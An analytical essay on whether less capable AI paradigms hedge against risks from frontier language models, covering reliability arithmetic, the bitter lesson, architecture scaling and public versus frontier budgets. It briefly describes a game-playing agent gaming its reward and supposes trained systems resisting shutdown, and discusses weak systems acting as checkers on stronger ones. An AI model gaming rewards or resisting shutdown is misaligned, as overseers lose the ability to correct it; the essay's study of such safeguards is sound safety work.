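# Whether AI paradigms that trail the capability frontier hedge against anything

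## What it means for a trailing kind of AI to be a hedge

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models. Developers make them by training a neural network, a mass of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections, to predict text, and then training it further on tasks such as coding and mathematics. There are other ways to build AI. In the 1970s researchers asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and wrote the answers into a program as hundreds of if-then rules. Today some laboratories train models to predict how a physical scene will change, and others want programs that learn by trial and error without human examples. Governments and donors fund some of this work, partly for safety, in the hope that if large language models go badly wrong, a system of another kind might not go wrong in the same way.

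The other kinds of AI are usually much less capable, so people who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about whether a weaker system of a different design protects anyone from a stronger one. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount of it arises because people have different uses in mind for the weaker system.

### Terms

A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, such as large neural networks trained on text, hand-written logic, or models of physical dynamics. How basic a difference must be to count as a new paradigm is partly a matter of taste. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) treats the history of language models as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots tuned on human feedback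 in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering in 2024. An alternative can branch off at any point. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would drop language models but keep deep learning. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, would combine deep learning with something else. For hedging, where an alternative branches off probably matters more than whether it is called a new paradigm, since two systems can inherit the same faults from what they share.

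The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. Unreleased systems count because they can be well ahead of public ones, and comparing an alternative only with public systems would then underestimate how far it trails. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than its Astra model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

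A trailing paradigm is one whose best systems are clearly less capable than the frontier on the tasks in question. World models, which learn to predict how the world will look after some action, are a current example. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, called today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to an early OpenAI language model that is very weak by current standards. Whether a paradigm trails depends on the task. According to the same article, a language model that has absorbed every driving manual still cannot drive a car, while the model inside a Waymo taxi can drive but could not write an article. An alternative reaches capability parity when it does the relevant tasks about as well as the frontier.

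An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. For example, in OpenAI's early days, researchers trained programs to race boats in a video game, but the programs circled endlessly to collect points and ignored the finish line. Misalignment is one failure mode, meaning a particular way a system can go wrong. Safety techniques also have failure modes, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines as conditions in which there is a non-negligible chance that a technique fails to provide safety. One failure mode of training on human ratings is that the raters may be unable to judge a superhuman system's work.

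In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure happens when two or more systems fail together for the same reason. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) gives the example of two pressure relief valves that both fail to open because someone set their opening pressures too high. The second valve protects against the first one sticking, but not against a mistake made on both. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a similar problem in groups of AI agents that share one underlying model. They can all fail on the same input, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

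A hedge pays off when the main bet fails, which is a stricter condition than being a good investment. A second paradigm that succeeds and fails along with language models is not a hedge, even though it might earn its backers a lot of money.

### The sceptic's argument

The case against trailing paradigms as protection is short:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI would come from the most capable systems in use, because weaker ones cannot do that much damage.
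2. A weaker and safer system somewhere else neither removes those systems nor restrains them.
3. So the alternative has to displace them, and people will not switch to it until it does the work about as well.
4. Until it reaches parity and displaces them, it changes nothing.

Dung and Mai point out that AI systems at the level of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, yet "let's only build 2010-level AI" is not a workable safety plan, because too many people gain too much from building something better. They use the term "safety tax" for whatever developers give up, usually performance, to make a system safe. The higher the tax, the stronger the incentive to avoid it. The writer Gwern made a similar point years earlier in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A linear model, one of the simplest statistical models, may be extremely safe and predictable, but it would be hopeless to expect everyone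 to use one instead of a neural network.

Gwern's essay also explains why the pressure persists. Suppose a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions. However fast the program becomes, a firm that keeps the overseer can at most double its speed, while a rival that removes the overseer has no such limit. Governments reason the same way about each other. Axios quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent arguing that the United States cannot pause because China will not. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies the argument to a specific proposal for an AI that predicts and explains but does not act, arguing that its builders "will always be behind" laboratories that let their systems explore.

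Step 1 of the argument needs the words "in use", which cover less than one might think in some fields and more in others. An essay on AI as "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of them rely on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression with a small set of handpicked inputs. Institutions therefore still use very old methods for consequential decisions, and where mistakes could do serious harm, they can take decades to adopt new ones. This qualifies the claim that everybody rushes to the most capable system, but it does not make the trailing paradigm a hedge. A developer can use its strongest model internally long before any court or hospital adopts it, and a catastrophe could begin inside the developer.

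The sceptic's argument depends mainly on step 2. Building one system does not remove another, but it may restrain the other, depending on where it is deployed. A safe system in a different laboratory restrains nothing, but one whose approval the frontier system needs before acting might restrain it quite a lot, if it is good enough to judge what it sees. Dung and Mai expect the predict-and-explain design to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so that decision makers will be tempted to pass it over, but they also note that it could in principle serve as a guardrail on other systems. The sceptic's conclusion follows if an alternative can help only by displacing frontier systems, which the sceptic assumes without showing.

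### When diversity lowers risk and when it raises it

Having more kinds of AI is not necessarily safer than having fewer, as simple arithmetic shows. The opposite intuition is old and reasonable, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) opens with two familiar cases that support it: genetic diversity protects a population from a virus that would otherwise wipe it out, and a network of computers all running the same software can fall to a single exploit.

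Take two AI systems, A and B. Each has a 2% chance of failing badly, and the two chances are independent. If either failure is enough for disaster, the risk is the sum of the two chances minus the overlap:

P(A or B) = 0.02 + 0.02 − (0.02 × 0.02) = 0.0396, or 3.96%.

If disaster requires both to fail, the risk is the product:

P(A and B) = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

With system A alone, the risk was 2%. Adding the same system B either nearly doubles that risk or divides it by fifty, depending on how the two are connected. Engineers call the arrangement that nearly doubles it a series system, and the textbook example in Hillier is a car that needs both its engine and its transmission. The other is a parallel system, which fails only if every part fails. ReliaSoft's *System Analysis Reference* gives the example of a load held in place by two rigid members, either of which can hold it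 alone.

AI systems can be arranged in series or in parallel. If a new company releases a powerful system of a new kind and lets it act freely alongside the existing ones, the systems are in series, and the world has one more thing that can go wrong. The new system's chance of failure may also be higher than 2%. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now heads Convergent Research, told Transformer that AI modelled on the brain "might be pretty dangerous". Marblestone reasons that language models pick up roughly normal human values from the text they learn from, while a system that learns only from its own experience does not start with those values. The systems are in parallel if an operator lets the frontier system act only when a second system approves, because a harmful action then requires both to fail.

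All this assumed independence, which is the part most likely to be wrong. In general the chance of a joint failure is the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B fails given that A has. For two systems that each fail 2% of the time, the results run as follows:

| How the failures are related | Risk if either failure is enough | Risk if both must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.96% | 0.04% |
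| B fails in half the cases where A fails | 3% | 1% |
| A and B always fail together | 2% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, moderate dependence multiplies the risk by 25, and complete dependence removes the benefit. In Dung and Mai's more dramatic example, ten independent safety techniques that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk is one in ten, which is worse than relying on a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a different maker or architecture does not guarantee independence.

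Now suppose B is much worse than A, as a trailing system may well be, and fails 20% of the time. In series, the risk rises to 21.6%. In parallel, if the failures are independent, it falls to 0.4%, a fifth of what it was with A alone. So a mediocre second system can be worth having in parallel but harmful in series. The failures may not be independent, though, because weak systems tend to fail on hard cases, and the frontier system presumably fails on those too.

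### Four jobs for a trailing system

A trailing system can be connected to the frontier in four main ways, and each makes a different demand on it.

- A replacement is a system that people use instead of the frontier system. To help, it must do the work well enough that they actually give the frontier system up.
- A checker judges the frontier system's output or proposed actions before they take effect. It must recognise the bad ones reliably, without stopping so many good ones that the operator switches it off.
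- A second opinion is a system whose answer someone combines with the frontier system's answer. It must be right often enough where the frontier system is wrong to improve the combined answer.
- A fallback takes over when the frontier system fails or is withdrawn. It must do the essential part of the job acceptably, and it must survive whatever took the frontier system out.

Only the replacement has to meet the sceptic's full demand for parity. Partial replacement may also be worse than none. If only half the users switch, both systems are running and either can cause a disaster, so the series arithmetic applies.

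A checker may need less ability than the system it checks if judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. Dung and Mai list the case where judging is not easier among the general failure modes of safety techniques, and it would hurt a weak checker most.

The value of a second opinion depends heavily on how the two answers are combined. Averaging two forecasts helps as long as their errors partly cancel. Acting whenever either system recommends it brings back the series problem, because one bad recommendation is then enough to cause a bad action.

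The hard part of using a fallback may be timing, because somebody has to notice the failure while there is still something to save. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual also lists a relevant dependency, in which one component's failure can force another to work beyond what its designers intended. A backup that handles a tenth of the usual workload may not cope if it suddenly has to handle all of it. Dung and Mai discuss a slower kind of fallback, in which researchers keep a training method in reserve. If systems trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a method less likely to produce that resistance.

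### Insurance against a stall and insurance against a catastrophe

People who recommend betting on several kinds of AI often fear quite different disasters. One is that the frontier stops improving, which would threaten progress or the money invested in it. Joshi (2025), in *The world needs to hedge its AI bets*, worried that companies were about to spend several trillion dollars on infrastructure, much of it for running language models, and might be backing the wrong technology. In May 2025 the think tank AEI summarised a RAND Corporation report in which researchers doubted that ever larger language models would lead to human-level general AI. The title of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, which features Marcus, presents the same worry as a financial one.

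Scaling, the practice of improving models by making them bigger, has not stalled so far, and Transformer found little hard evidence in 2026 that it will stop working any time soon. Even if it did, the AI companies would have good reason to invest in other paradigms themselves. Astral Codex Ten expects that they would spend a few months trying existing proposals for new paradigms and then continue from where they had left off.

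The other disaster is that the frontier keeps improving and becomes dangerous. Groups like LawZero worry about this, and its co-president Yoshua Bengio wants an AI that reports honestly on the world and has no hidden drives. Companies have much less reason to pay for a hedge against this disaster, because they bear the safety tax while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that publicly financed projects may be better placed to do the work.

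The two kinds of hedge also differ in how far behind the alternative is when people need it. If the frontier stalls, the gap shrinks as the alternative catches up. If the frontier becomes dangerous, the most likely reason is that it has become more capable, and the alternative must then do its job while it is far behind. A single paradigm can even hedge against one disaster and make the other more likely. A brain-like design that restarted stalled progress would be a great success for investors who had hedged against a stall, but the new frontier would be a powerful kind of system that nobody has experience keeping safe.

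## The bitter lesson and the forecast that alternatives stay behind

The sceptic assumes that an alternative has to catch up with the frontier before it can help. Many people in AI also doubt that most alternatives will ever catch up, and they often cite Richard Sutton's short blog post *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that methods that exploit large amounts of computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise.

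### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which is roughly true over a single project, so they try to get better results by building their own knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying to the researcher, but the gains eventually run out. The built-in knowledge also complicates the program, which makes it harder to put more computation to good use. Meanwhile computation has become much cheaper, and somebody with a simpler method that can use more of it takes the lead. Sutton names two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation: search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning.

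The essay's first case is chess. Many researchers had tried to capture how strong players understand the game. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching deeply through possible moves, those researchers objected that people didn't play this way. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Early Go programs used human knowledge and special features of the game to avoid searching, which proved useless or worse once others made search work at scale. Learning also mattered, since a program can play against itself to learn a value function, which estimates from a position how the game is likely to end.

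In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and more data. Early computer vision looked for edges, "generalized cylinders" (tube-like solids that make up an object) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of distinctive patches of an image). Modern networks learn their own features and keep only a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same filter across the whole image.

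Chess supports Sutton's lesson less clearly than his essay suggests. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature gave a rook about half credit for a file blocked by its own side's pawn if the pawn might soon capture something, and this was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which fits the lesson much better because it started with only the rules, came two decades later. Nielsen guesses that its approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. If so, anyone who needed a strong chess program in 1997 and took the lesson literally would have made the wrong choice. Sutton writes that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and Nielsen complains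 that this could mean five years or a hundred.

### What the lesson predicts

The forecast is that if computation keeps getting cheaper, a method that turns extra computation into better results will eventually beat a method whose results depend on what its designers knew. That prospect is unfavorable for systems like the rule-based medical program of the 1970s, because more computing power would not have given that program any new rules.

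Sutton's essay does not mention transformers or language models, and the bitter lesson does not predict that either will win. A network with a different internal design, a world model trained on video and a program that learns from its own experience are all learning methods that can use more computation. They may still lose, but it would have to be for some other reason. The lesson could even count against the leading paradigm if that paradigm owes its position to human knowledge, because Sutton expects more general methods to overtake such paradigms.

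Built-in knowledge also keeps its value in fields where it is exact. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on the example of lattice field theory, which simulates subatomic physics on a grid. Ordinary deep learning was close to hopeless there until researchers built the known symmetries of the physics into the network. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind added that the bitter lesson applies more where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Nobody trains a neural network to be a pocket calculator or an operating system. Programs that check mathematical proofs follow exact rules, as calculators do, so the lesson is a poor guide to them.

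### Sutton, Brooks and the record since

People who favour scaling up language models often cite the essay, but Sutton is less sure that it supports them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, namely everything people have written. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

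Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that in principle they could, but that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people get locked into it. This is the most testable part of Sutton's view, and so far the evidence is against it. Frontier developers do roughly what Patel described, because they train language models further, largely by trial and error. By the time of the interview, such models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later one of them produced OpenAI's Millennium Prize proof.

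Sutton's reply to the mathematical results, as he told Patel, is that mathematics is closer to planning, because the goal is clear and the consequences can be computed, whereas the physical world has to be learned. His complaint that language models do not keep learning after deployment also still has force. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with the new company's two founders, gives Sutton's estimate that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. But Sutton's alternative does not exist yet. At a Shanghai conference that month, he presented a design called OaK, in which an agent sets its own sub-problems and learns skills for solving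 them. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, a Chinese news report on the talk, wrote that he admitted nobody can build it right away and that human-level general AI might take another 5, 10 or 20 years.

The best-known reply to the essay, *A Better Lesson* by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, came within a week. Brooks mainly argues that AI still depends on human ingenuity, now applied to different parts of the work. People invented convolution, which spares a network from having to learn that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. People also design the networks, choose the training methods and assemble the data. When they leave something out, the network can make mistakes. Brooks describes a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, which a person would not do because stop signs are red.

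Brooks was right that progress still takes human ingenuity. Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, and Kimi (2026) credits a list of human design changes along with better data and training recipes. But according to the same announcement, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work late in the project on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run a model on its chips. This is awkward for Brooks, because some of the ingenuity now comes from computers and presumably grows with computation. Patel had suggested to Sutton that hand-crafted solutions might make sense again if automated AI researchers become as plentiful as computing power. Sutton replied that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70. A large supply of automated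 researchers may matter a good deal for trailing paradigms, because the main handicap of hand-written systems has always been the number of experts needed to write them.

Brooks also objected that training was becoming too expensive for universities, which he thought unsustainable, and that some chip designers reported the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. Training did become too expensive for universities, but the computation used for it kept growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. The classic pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, gives only about 1.4-fold a year. Better-adapted chips explain some of the difference, but much of it must come from developers buying more chips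 and running them for longer. Sutton's explanation is therefore incomplete, and the missing part is bad for alternatives, because a bigger budget helps only the paradigm that gets it, while cheaper chips help every paradigm equally.

### The hardware lottery

Brooks's last objection was that designers of specialised chips have to commit to a particular kind of network. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) turned this into a general account of why some research ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

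Hooker's main example is neural networks, which the available hardware first held back and then helped. Training one takes enormous numbers of simple multiplications that a computer can do in parallel. Ordinary processors work through instructions largely one after another and spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, proved much better suited to this arithmetic. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. Symbolic AI had benefited from the available tools earlier, because its what-if rules fitted the programming languages LISP and Prolog, and much of the specialised AI hardware of the 1980s was suited to those languages.

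This complicates Sutton's history, since only a particular kind of computation became cheap. It also puts new methods at a disadvantage. Hooker describes capsule networks, an unusual image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance collapsed on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. A new chip took two to three years and typically $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it paid off only if people used it for more than three years, so manufacturers designed for methods that were already popular. Hooker concedes that nobody can say whether capsule networks would have won on hardware that suited them better. The same uncertainty weakens later claims of this sort, such as the suggestion in *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) that chips tuned for transformers may be holding back text diffusion, another way of generating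 text.

The software half of the lottery may be getting weaker. If a model can write fast kernels for an unfamiliar design, as K3 did for Moonshot, trying out such a design takes less work. The hardware half is harder to weaken. K3 also designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run, but the chip exists only in simulation.

### Architectures compared at equal scale

If hardware and money hold alternatives back, then an alternative should do about as well as a transformer given the same data and computation. Researchers have run this test many times, mostly on recurrent networks, which are fairly closely related to the transformer.

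A transformer uses attention to compare each word in a text with every earlier word, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the work. A recurrent network instead updates a running summary of fixed size with each new word, so the work only doubles, but the summary cannot hold everything. Older recurrent networks also had to read one word at a time during training, which left much of a GPU's parallel capacity unused. The designers of newer ones, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, in effect escaped the hardware lottery by simplifying the update rules to suit GPUs.

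At small and medium scale, the newer designs are competitive with transformers. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (2026) recounts an early result in which a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable connections) beat transformers of its own size and matched some twice as large. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and xLSTM made smaller prediction errors than the transformer at every computing budget they tried. This result calls for some caution because xLSTM is their own design and the transformer was a 2023 model, Llama 2. According to *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026), however, Mamba and RWKV still make poor use of the matrix units in GPUs and are less proven above 100 billion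 parameters, and the largest transformers match or beat them on broad tests.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, probably offers the most informative comparison. The team started from Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones, and trained the resulting hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with nearly the same recipe. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer tokens. On a test of very long texts it scored 85.0 against the transformer's 70.9, but more than half of that gain came from a different technique for extending the model to long texts. With the transformer's own technique, the hybrid scored 76.9.

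Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent networks at a range of smaller sizes, up to about 1 billion parameters, and fitted the same formula to each design:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The exponents α and β govern how quickly the error shrinks as the model and its data grow, while A and B set how high it starts. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable across the three designs, but B differed. With the exponents fixed at 0.22, it was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because D's exponent is so small, a 12% lower B reduces the error as much as training on roughly 1.8 times more data. Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid needs 1.3 times less data than the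 transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times less at 70 billion. The purely recurrent network needs more data than the transformer at 1 billion, but 1.7 times less at 70 billion. The larger figures are extrapolations, and when Merrill and colleagues projected the error at one large computing budget, the margin of uncertainty included the possibility that the hybrid has no advantage.

Different exponents would have been much more serious. Suppose that, above the unavoidable minimum, the leader's error falls as a/C^p and the rival's as b/C^q, where C is the computation spent on training. To match the leader, the rival needs this many times as much computation:

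(b/a)^(1/q) × C^(p/q − 1)

If p and q are equal, C drops out and the rival's handicap is the same at every scale. If the leader's exponent is larger, the handicap grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues found this second pattern when they compared transformers with the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and they extrapolate a factor of about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But if the pattern is right, a donor who kept funding LSTMs as an alternative would have seen the gap widen every year.

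So architecture can cause a lag that more funding would not fix, but the newer recurrent designs apparently don't have this problem. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. On the Olmo projections, switching to a hybrid multiplies effective compute by 1.3 to 1.9. When training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, that gain equals two to six months of growth. An advantage of this size would not be enough for a paradigm to catch up if lack of funding had left it years behind, and a paradigm with a similar disadvantage could make up for it with a modestly larger budget.

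One company did spend the money, and its results support this reading. *Kimi Linear* reports that Moonshot's hybrid with 48 billion parameters beat a full-attention version trained with the same recipe. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that Kimi K3 is essentially the hybrid scaled up to 2.8 trillion parameters. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 are recurrent, and Moonshot kept all 69 in the version it released in November 2026. K3 still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models when it came out, but a design that is three quarters recurrent does not keep a model far from the frontier. Nobody can attribute the remaining gap to the recurrent layers, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their architectures.

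Nobody has yet run this experiment on a purely recurrent model of that size. Large models keep some attention because it helps with retrieval. When Merrill and colleagues asked small networks to retrieve one entry from a list, the purely recurrent ones got worse as the list grew, while the hybrids stayed perfect. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), a more recent comparison of recurrent designs, still describes frontier models as using them in hybrids.

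These results also cover only a narrow range of alternatives. A recurrent language model learns from the same text as a transformer and has the same task of predicting the next word. Its results show that a language model's architecture can change without the model falling behind, but this may not be the kind of difference that someone worried about misalignment wants. Nobody has given world models, or systems that learn only from experience, a frontier-sized budget on the same tasks, so it remains unclear how much of their lag is due to a lack of funding. For hand-written rules, Sutton's history is still the best evidence available, and it suggests that funding was never the main problem.

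### What the forecast leaves open

All of Sutton's cases compare how well two approaches do the same task, such as playing chess or recognising words. A forecast based on such comparisons is relevant to whether one approach can replace another, but much less relevant to whether it can check the other's work, offer a second opinion or serve as a fallback. For example, a program that knows only the rules of chess would lose to a child who has played for a month, however much computing power it had, but it would still catch an illegal move by the strongest chess engine. It could not tell whether a legal move was a blunder, however, and some dangerous actions by an AI system may resemble blunders more than illegal moves.

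## Public budgets against frontier spending, and ARIA's change of plan

If paradigms such as world models lag partly for lack of money, a government could in principle supply it. The amount needed depends on what counts as the cost of a frontier model. A rich country could afford the training run that produces the finished model, but the whole effort around that run costs tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than the budget of any public programme for an alternative paradigm.

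### What the frontier costs

Epoch AI, which tracks AI spending and computing power, found in 2024 that the cost of the final training run behind a leading model had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the group's later estimates, which show that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Growth since 2024 therefore looks a little slower. Both sets of estimates spread the price of the chips over their working life and count only the share for the time a run uses them, plus electricity. A newcomer who had to rent chips or buy them outright would probably pay more.

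Before the final run, developers also run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research computing spending that went on final runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million (9.6%) went on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed when they went public in January 2026 that they had spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over a year. Final runs made up an estimated 12.3% of this spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or about 12% at MiniMax without its video models.

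So a donor funding a $50 million final run should expect a total computing bill of about $220 million at MiniMax's ratio, or $520 million at OpenAI's. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can see what has already worked for others. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, so the question remains open. But developers of a new paradigm have nobody ahead of them to learn from, so their backers should probably plan on OpenAI's ratio or worse.

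Laboratories also need computing power to answer customers' requests. The best source on a laboratory's whole computing bill is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the first-half bill was nearly four times that of the same period a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third-quarter bill at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. The bill has therefore grown about ninetyfold while the most expensive training run has grown about tenfold, so the price of a run is an increasingly poor guide to what a leading laboratory spends.

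Some of the $10 billion reflects the higher price of getting computing quickly. Half of it went on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, according to the amended November filing reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has also signed about $895 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI is spending on a similar scale, with about $50 billion committed to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

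*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts staff alongside hardware and energy because they are expensive too. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, but subtraction gives an upper limit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts total operating expenses at $17.5 billion for the quarter. Subtracting the computing bill and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations leaves about $5.5 billion for staff and everything else, and computing costs nearly twice that.

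### What governments spend

Public research money, by contrast, mostly goes to people. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has about $9 billion a year for research in all sciences, and much of that pays researchers and their students. Governments have also begun to buy computing power for AI. In January 2023 a US federal task force proposed a shared service for researchers, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), costing $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF launched a smaller pilot a year later, with resources from other agencies and companies. Canada announced a C$2 billion computing strategy in 2024. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that it wants to build with private partners.

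*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the smallest programme discussed here and the one most closely connected to hedging. ARIA funds ambitious research that others might not. The dollar figures below for European, Canadian and British programmes use rough exchange rates.

| Spending | Amount | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
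| Most expensive final training run, to July 2026 (Poleg) | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Computing for one run |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 (Denain and Wu) | About $5 billion in a year | Experiments (about 90%) and final runs |
| Anthropic's computing bill, third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI) | Nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year | Computing for research and for customers |
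| OpenAI's computing commitment, 2026 (Epoch AI) | About $50 billion in a year | Computing for research and for customers |
| US National Science Foundation | About $9 billion a year | People and equipment in all fields |
| NAIRR, as proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | Shared computing and data |
| EU gigafactory fund, announced 2025 | €20 billion (about $23 billion) over several years | Building data centres |
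| Canada's computing strategy, announced 2024 | C$2 billion (about $1.4 billion) over five years | Computing |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2027 | £59 million (about $77 million) in total | Research teams |

Anthropic now spends slightly more on computing in a quarter than the NSF spends on all of science in a year. ARIA's whole programme would pay for about 17 hours of Anthropic's computing. Only the European fund is of a comparable size, and it would pay for about 60% of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which Epoch AI estimates costs $38 billion up front.

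This comparison is a bit unfair to ARIA, because a mathematician working on a theory of verification does not need a data centre. If a researcher costs £200,000 a year with overheads, £18 million would pay for a respectable group of 45 for two years. ARIA is more likely to have trouble hiring them. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic earns roughly $14 million in revenue per employee, so it can pay salaries that no public body would match.

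The table also overstates what public budgets offer trailing paradigms, because most of the public computing in it is for the leading paradigm. The European Commission wants its gigafactories to train very large models, and most researchers who apply for shared AI computing presumably work on neural networks too. A trailing paradigm would get a fraction of these programmes, perhaps a small one.

### From a funding gap to a lag in years

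Budget ratios of a hundred or a thousand to one sound hopeless, but they correspond to shorter delays than one might expect. Suppose that the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor G each year and that an alternative always has a fraction f of it. Going back L years divides the frontier's effective compute by G^L. The alternative is therefore where the frontier was L years ago if

f = 1/G^L, which gives L = ln(1/f) / ln(G)

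The lag in years for several values of f is:

| Alternative's share of frontier effective compute | Lag if G = 4 | Lag if G = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| 0.1% | 5 years | 3 years |
| 0.01% | 6.6 years | 4 years |

Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so G = 4 roughly describes a frontier that improves only by spending more. If cheaper chips and better methods together made each dollar go 2.5 times as far every year, G would be 10.

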